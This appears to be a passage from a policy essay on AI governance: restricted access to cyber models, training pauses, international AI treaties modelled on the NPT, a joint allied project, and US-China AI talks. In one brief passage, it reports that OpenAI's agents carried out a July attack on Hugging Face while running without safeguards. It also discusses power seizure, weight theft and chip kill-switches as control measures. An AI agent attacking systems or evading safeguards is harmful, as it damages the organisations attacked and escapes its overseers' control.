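Access also gives security companies a commercial advantage. Approved partners can build OpenAI's cyber models into products they sell, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A start-up that OpenAI turns down has to compete with them using a weaker tool. Google tells companies that want to join Fairwind to contact their Google Cloud representative, which gives it a chance to sell them other services. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make decisions about access easier to defend. In July, Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model, according to TechRepublic's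 *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Restrictions can also leave defenders without help during an attack. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, a security specialist said that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out. Safeguards blocked the staff, but the agents were running without the production safeguards that OpenAI believes would have stopped them.

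The security benefit of restricting any one model should shrink with time. If open-weight models match it in four to nine months, roughly the range Epoch AI's figures suggested earlier, attackers can then use those models without permission. A restriction that lasts much longer mainly hurts people who obey it. I therefore think companies should set a review date when they announce each restriction. Even with review dates, if companies restrict each new model, the same few hundred organisations will always be one model ahead.

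### Who would pay for the delay?

Small firms and independent researchers have a harder time getting approval. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to smaller security firms, maintainers of open-source software, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws, but individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red. OpenAI does offer subsidised access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Even with a subsidy, an organisation with no security staff may not know how to use the tool.

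Price matters more in poorer countries. Argon costs at least $20 a month in the Gemini app, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. A year's subscription at that US price equals about a tenth of Kenya's economic output per person, compared with about 0.3% in the United States. A training pause might help users in poorer countries if competition lowered the price of existing models. But speakers of languages with little text online would wait longer for models that understand them well, unless somebody adapted a smaller or open-weight model.

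How a pause would affect patients depends largely on what it covers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10^25 operations to train, so most proposals would not restrict specialised tools like it. Clinical trials already under way would also continue. Patients would lose the benefit of any discoveries that require a stronger general-purpose model.

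Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a one-year pause delays it by a year. Counting only people alive today, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800,000. If superintelligence would soon prevent nearly every death, a year's delay would instead lead to around 60 million deaths, and the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to make up for them. People who expect AI to cure ageing therefore have much more reason to oppose a pause than people who expect a few good drugs, even if both groups agree about the danger.

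Wide access can also harm people, many of whom would never use the model. A town's water utility with one computer technician may take months to install a security update. If everyone gets a model like Mythos at once, criminals can start using it the same day. The utility needs the large technology companies to find and fix the flaws in its software first, and then it needs someone to install the fixes.

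## Would an international agreement concentrate AI in a few hands?

Much of the displacement described so far happens because rules stop at national borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused. If a rule covered every country, developers couldn't legally move restricted work elsewhere. But its enforcers would need the power to find chips anywhere in the world, refuse permission to anyone and punish governments that disobeyed, and a developer that thought they were unfair couldn't move out of their reach.

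### A ban that binds everyone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. A Brazilian university might therefore need two foreign governments to agree to a run of 10^22 operations, which costs about $17,000 at the chip prices assumed earlier.

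The draft agreement would give governments 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Countries outside the agreement would struggle to buy any AI chips. The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods and faster AI chips, since either could make the limits on computing useless.

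An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body below it. The draft leaves open what would end the ban, which might last for decades. It suggests waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success, and perhaps until there is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A ban that applies to everyone could therefore end with a single project developing AI. Either government could also keep the ban in force by refusing to agree to lift it.

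The ban treats all new training alike, but companies could keep running their existing models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took over 60 times the computation that the draft allows. Nobody could legally train a rival from scratch, and research that might make it possible to train one with less computation would be restricted too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep the best products while the ban lasted, though they could hardly improve them. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, so its decisions would also determine which companies gained a commercial advantage.

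Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse powers to track chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control superintelligence with very little public oversight. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is many decades away, governments would have those powers for a long time before the ban prevented anything.

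### National licences and common inspectors

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a looser arrangement in which each government would decide which companies could train frontier models. An international agency would set common standards, check that companies and governments followed them, and help other countries share the benefits of AI. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted nuclear power since 1957 while checking that nobody diverts it to weapons.

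The agency's power would come from export controls on chips. A country could import large numbers of the newest chips only if the agency had found it compliant. Stockpiling would not help other countries for long, because chips go out of date quickly.

Several companies could stay at the frontier under this system, but the power would lie more with the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For example, a careful company in the United Arab Emirates could lose its supply of chips if its government failed an inspection.

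Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China. The agency would then restrain DeepSeek only by denying it chips, and much of the displacement problem would return. Progress might also be slow. The IAEA did not agree on its model terms for inspections until the early 1970s.

### One joint project

Belfield also explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies pay for shared data centres to train the most advanced models. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, whose members paid different shares and got different levels of access. The data centres would be in the United States, and he expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the other participants.

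Chip makers would sell the project their newest chips first, and eventually perhaps sell them to nobody else. Other developers would have to train on older chips, so the project wouldn't need a law against competitors. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate frontier training further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but he thinks rising costs have already caused most of the concentration.

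Those four projects are all Western. Belfield rules out Chinese membership because of the risk of espionage, so China could still have its own frontier project even if the plan succeeded.

### A slowdown with many developers

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A partly to avoid a monopoly. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would have "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, AI research would become transparent, and many companies and countries could nearly catch up with the frontier.

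Having many developers doesn't guarantee that most people share in the wealth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year, but only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The rest would depend on whoever owned the AI systems, or on a government that taxed the owners.

The plan also has a drawback if the deal collapses, because several developers would then start racing from nearly level positions, whereas a single project would have a lead it could use to be careful.

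| Design | Who controls the chips | Who inspects | Who may do frontier research | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (MIRI's draft) | Private or public owners, under monitoring; an international body approves transfers | The technical body, and the US and China separately | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | The US and China, by consensus |
| National licences, common inspectors | Companies in compliant countries | National regulators and an international agency | Licensed companies | Regulators, for each training run; chip exporters, for each country |
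| Joint project | The project, which gets the newest chips first | American authorities, perhaps with an international agency | The project and its partners | In practice, the US government |
| Plan A | Owners of declared data centres | The US and China, checking each other | Several companies in several countries, slowly | Presumably the governments that made the deal |

### Would one project be safer?

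A single project with no rivals would have much less reason to hurry. In Gan's model of the race, each of three laboratories accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the danger by at least about 8.3 percentage points. With two laboratories, the threshold is about 4.3 points. With one, it is 0.25 points, the same as under a common rule binding all three. An allied project with one Chinese rival would therefore still face about half the pressure that three competing laboratories do.

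One project could also be easier to protect from thieves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or the company's own insiders. A government could impose security clearances and sealed workrooms, though some researchers would refuse to work that way. If each of four companies had a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. A single project would attract more spies, but it would still be safer than the four together if its risk stayed below 34%.

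One argument against a single project is that if everybody uses models from the same training run, any hidden flaw will be in all of them, and no competitor will have an equally strong model with which to find it. Belfield shares this worry, and also expects a joint project to be more bureaucratic than the market.

A president, a general or a few executives might also use the project to seize power. If there are four projects, plotters have more places to try, but the three they don't control have systems that could help courts, legislators or soldiers resist. That protection depends on the other projects being close behind, and if AI is improving fast enough, even a three-month lead could be decisive. People who expect very fast recursive self-improvement therefore have less reason to rely on competition as a safeguard.

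Four American companies can also check one another better than they can check the US government. In June 2026, after one export-control order, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide. A project that allies could actually block would give more protection against the US government than four companies that all have to obey it.

Belfield argues that an allied project would be harder to misuse than a purely national one. President Roosevelt's government hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from Congress and even the vice president. Allies and investors would demand more information than Congress got before they paid. But Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, and still had no say in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. Allies therefore have good reason to want their rights in writing before they contribute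 anything.

### What could restrain it?

| Check | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by Congress and the courts | Illegal use at home | Slow, and secrecy may keep judges and legislators from learning enough |
| Allies' freedom to leave | Decisions that most allies strongly oppose | Matters less once the project has its chips and models |
| A veto for every member | One government acting alone | Deadlock, including over when to end a restriction |
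| Chips that need several members' approval to start training | A secret or unauthorised training run | Doesn't stop anyone from misusing a finished model |
| Outside inspectors | False claims about safety or about what the project is doing | They can report a violation but may be unable to end it |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Abuses that only employees can see | Employees have to recognise the abuse and take the risk |

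The allies' freedom to leave gives them the most leverage at the beginning. The project would need Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, and Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to start their own project if the United States excluded them. Once the project had trained a model that could do most research by itself, the Netherlands leaving might delay the next model, but the project would still have the existing one.

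Controls built into the chips could last longer. Engineers could design chips that stop working without regular signed approval, which would cover the use of finished models as well as training. Whoever held the signing key could then switch off everyone else's AI, so the agreement's members would have to split the key among themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since.

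Formal votes or vetoes for the other members would be the strongest checks, but Belfield doubts that the United States, the most powerful member, would accept them, because the others could then outvote it or block its plans.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have already used a treaty to limit who may have a dangerous technology. MIRI's draft borrows from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), as did an earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The NPT took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty supports access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate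 in good faith towards disarmament.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear-armed countries and committed them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. If an AI treaty temporarily lets a few countries or a joint project continue frontier development, other countries have good reason to doubt that the privilege will end.

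Besides the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, five more have built nuclear weapons, and four still have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though nobody knows how many would have them without the treaty.

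The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Yet Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily, so the system mainly checks countries without nuclear weapons. Under an AI agreement, by contrast, inspectors would have to look hardest at the United States and China, which have the most to hide.

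American protection and pressure may explain some of the restraint that people credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea started a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. It ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the programme under strong pressure from Washington. Taiwan had accepted inspections but still worked secretly towards a bomb until the United States forced it to stop in 1988. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so they had a great deal to lose by defying it.

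Sweden better supports the case for crediting the treaty. It had no formal American security guarantee, but it gave up its nuclear weapons research and joined. The treaty probably also made American pressure more effective, because inspections produced evidence and a broken promise was easier to punish. Because the treaty and American pressure worked together, it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

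An AI agreement might need a guarantee like the United States' promise to defend South Korea, since a country that gives up frontier AI will want protection from countries that cheat. The United States can back that promise with nuclear weapons that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it keep. Under a complete ban on frontier AI, no country could legally build a stronger system to protect the others, so countries would have to rely on ordinary military power and on catching cheats early.

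An agreement on AI would be easier in some ways and harder in others than one on nuclear weapons. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear item has between six and 59 manufacturers. But a thief can copy a model's weights, which isn't possible with uranium. Countries can also run nuclear power stations without building bombs, while the same AI model may write software for one hospital and attack another. A country would therefore lose much more by giving up the strongest models than countries did by giving up nuclear weapons.

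An AI treaty would also have to work better than the NPT has, if Scher and colleagues are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. The world has so far survived five additional countries building the bomb. Even if the yearly chance of a successful breach of the AI treaty were only 1%, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26%.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

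The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both a day later but called the talks an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November.

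Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The report mentions no results from the round of talks planned for that month.

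Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system that made major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to tell each other about. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

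The announcements don't limit training, require chips to be located or admit foreign inspectors, so the dialogue doesn't yet change who may build frontier AI. But if both countries required their companies to report accidents, each government would know more about what its own developers were doing. An inspectorate would need that information too. MIRI's draft comes with a staged version that starts with similar steps to build confidence.
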